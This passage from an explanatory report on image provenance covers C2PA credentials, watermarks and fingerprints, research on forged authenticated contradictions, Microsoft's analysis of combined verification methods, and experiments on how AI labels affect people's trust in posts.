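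Someone who wants to deceive people can create the same contradiction on purpose. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) generated 500 AI images, watermarked them and signed them with credentials that recorded only an edit. The watermarks and the credentials each passed their own check.

Nemecek and colleagues say that C2PA does not require signers to disclose an AI origin, but this is true only of steps after the content is created. According to C2PA's guidance, a program that creates content must state what kind of source it came from, while a program that opens an existing picture only has to record that it opened one. Nemecek and colleagues also used a certificate they had made themselves. In C2PA's terms, their credentials were valid but not trusted, so a program that enforced the official trust list would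 not have accepted them.

Their solution is to read both marks and raise an alarm if the watermark indicates AI and the credential does not. This method classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including images they had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. The detector checked for a hidden 256-bit message and required at least 192 bits to match. An unmarked image should match about 128 by chance. If the bits behave like coin tosses, fewer than one in a trillion unmarked images would reach 192.

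The alarm does not show which mark is misleading. For example, a forger could have added an AI watermark to a genuine photo. The checker also needs access to the right watermark detector. In August 2026, Indicator and WITNESS examined 13 companies with AI tools and found that seven had no dedicated public detector. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised every test image from its own AI tool.

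### Microsoft's test of combined methods

Young and colleagues examined what a checker could conclude from signed metadata, a watermark and a fingerprint together. They listed 60 possible combinations of results and found that only 20 justified high confidence. These 20 come down to two cases:

- The file has a valid credential, and the hash in the credential matches the file.
- The credential is missing, but a watermark leads to a stored copy, and the hash in that copy matches the file.

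Both cases require an exact hash match. If a social network removes the metadata but doesn't change the picture, the watermark can restore full confidence. If it also compresses the picture, the watermark may still lead to the right credential, but the hash no longer matches. Young and colleagues would withhold such uncertain results from the public, who might trust them too much, but make them available to forensic investigators.

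They consider fingerprints useful to investigators but too prone to false matches to support a public verdict. Fingerprints also become expensive at scale because someone has to store images for people to compare by eye.

Young and colleagues also conclude that a conventional offline camera can't provide high confidence, because its owner may be able to tamper with it. They recommend signing inside protected hardware, as the Pixel 10 and iPhone 18 Pro do. Even then, they expect that attackers with a government's resources could defeat all three methods.

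A credential inside the file also protects readers' privacy better than one recovered through a watermark, because it needs no online lookup.

### Do labels improve people's judgement?

A label improves judgement if it helps people tell true posts from false ones. Suppose people believe 70% of true posts and 40% of false ones, a gap of 30 points. If labels reduce these figures to 65% and 25%, the gap grows to 40 points and judgement has improved. If both figures instead fall by 15 points, the gap stays at 30 and people have only become more distrustful.

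Several earlier experiments could not separate these effects because they used only misleading AI images. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, therefore also tested true claims and human-made pictures. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises the results:

| Post | Effect of using AI labels | Better judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| False claim with a labelled AI image | People believed it less | Yes |
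| True claim with a labelled AI image | People believed it less | No |
| False claim with a human-made image and no label | People believed it more | No |

The last result resembles the "implied truth effect" described in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026). When only some posts have a warning, people trust the rest more, even after researchers explain how the labelling works. This matters because many fakes on real platforms have no label. Rijsbosch and colleagues had experts examine 500 public posts, and only 33% of the realistic fakes on sensitive topics had a label from the platform. These fakes had a median of 160,000 views.

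Labels on text can also make readers believe it less. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment in which a representative sample of UK adults saw the same article, half of them with a label saying it was AI-generated. Those who saw the label considered the article less accurate, although the broader effects were limited. Since the article was the same, the result shows that the label increased doubt, but not that it improved judgement.

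People can also lose others' trust by disclosing that they used AI. *Unspectacular Feed* cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which this happened whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. In a study by Li and Lu, people responded better to AI-generated news images when the publisher said it used them to protect someone's privacy than when it said it used them to save money. But they still trusted the publisher less than when it used photographs.

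These experiments tested notices about AI rather than full provenance records, which Feng and colleagues tested in 2023 with 595 people in the United States and Britain. The records made people more sceptical of deceptive pictures, but an incomplete or invalid record also led some to disbelieve honest pictures. An expired certificate, like the one on the Arizona photo, could have the same effect.

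### Honest users and deceivers

Critics say that provenance systems record honest people while deceivers avoid being recorded. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) explains that this is hard to prevent because anyone can remove the metadata from an AI image before posting it. To discourage removal, platforms would have to treat a missing record as suspicious, and everyone with a genuine picture would then need a record too.

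A deceiver can also choose a tool that adds no marks. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey in which only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking and 18% used labelling like C2PA's. More tools may have added marks since the EU and California began to require them, but a model that runs on someone's own computer is hard to control. Microsoft's internal analysis, which Young and colleagues describe briefly, found that for some kinds of harm, none of the three methods would help much.

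The criticism is therefore largely correct about determined deceivers, but less so about careless ones, who may post a misleading picture without removing its marks. The systems are also unreliable for honest users. In the September test, the platforms left 39% of the uploads unlabelled even though nobody had tried to hide the AI files' origin.

Supporters reply that a signature can help the signer prove that material is genuine even if nobody else signs. If a newspaper signs its videos, readers can check that a clip with its logo is genuine, because an impostor can't produce the newspaper's signature without its key. Young and colleagues recommend provenance for protecting publishers from impersonation and certifying authentic material. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly treats the presence of a credential as evidence but draws no conclusion from its absence.

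Mara could benefit in the same way. If the police claim her photo of an officer is AI-generated, she can send the original file directly to an editor, so it doesn't matter that social networks strip credentials. The editor can check the signature even if no other photographers at the demonstration signed their photos.

Using signatures to prove that something is genuine requires records only from people who want to offer proof. Exposing deceivers with signatures works only if nearly everyone has records, including people who gain nothing from them. Proving authenticity therefore intrudes much less on privacy, and signatures already do it better than they expose deceivers.

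A valid credential still doesn't prove that the scene was real. Jia and colleagues argue that the evidence should be stronger when a mistake would do more harm. A valid credential might be enough for an editor to call Mara back, but the editor should speak to witnesses before accusing the officer in print.
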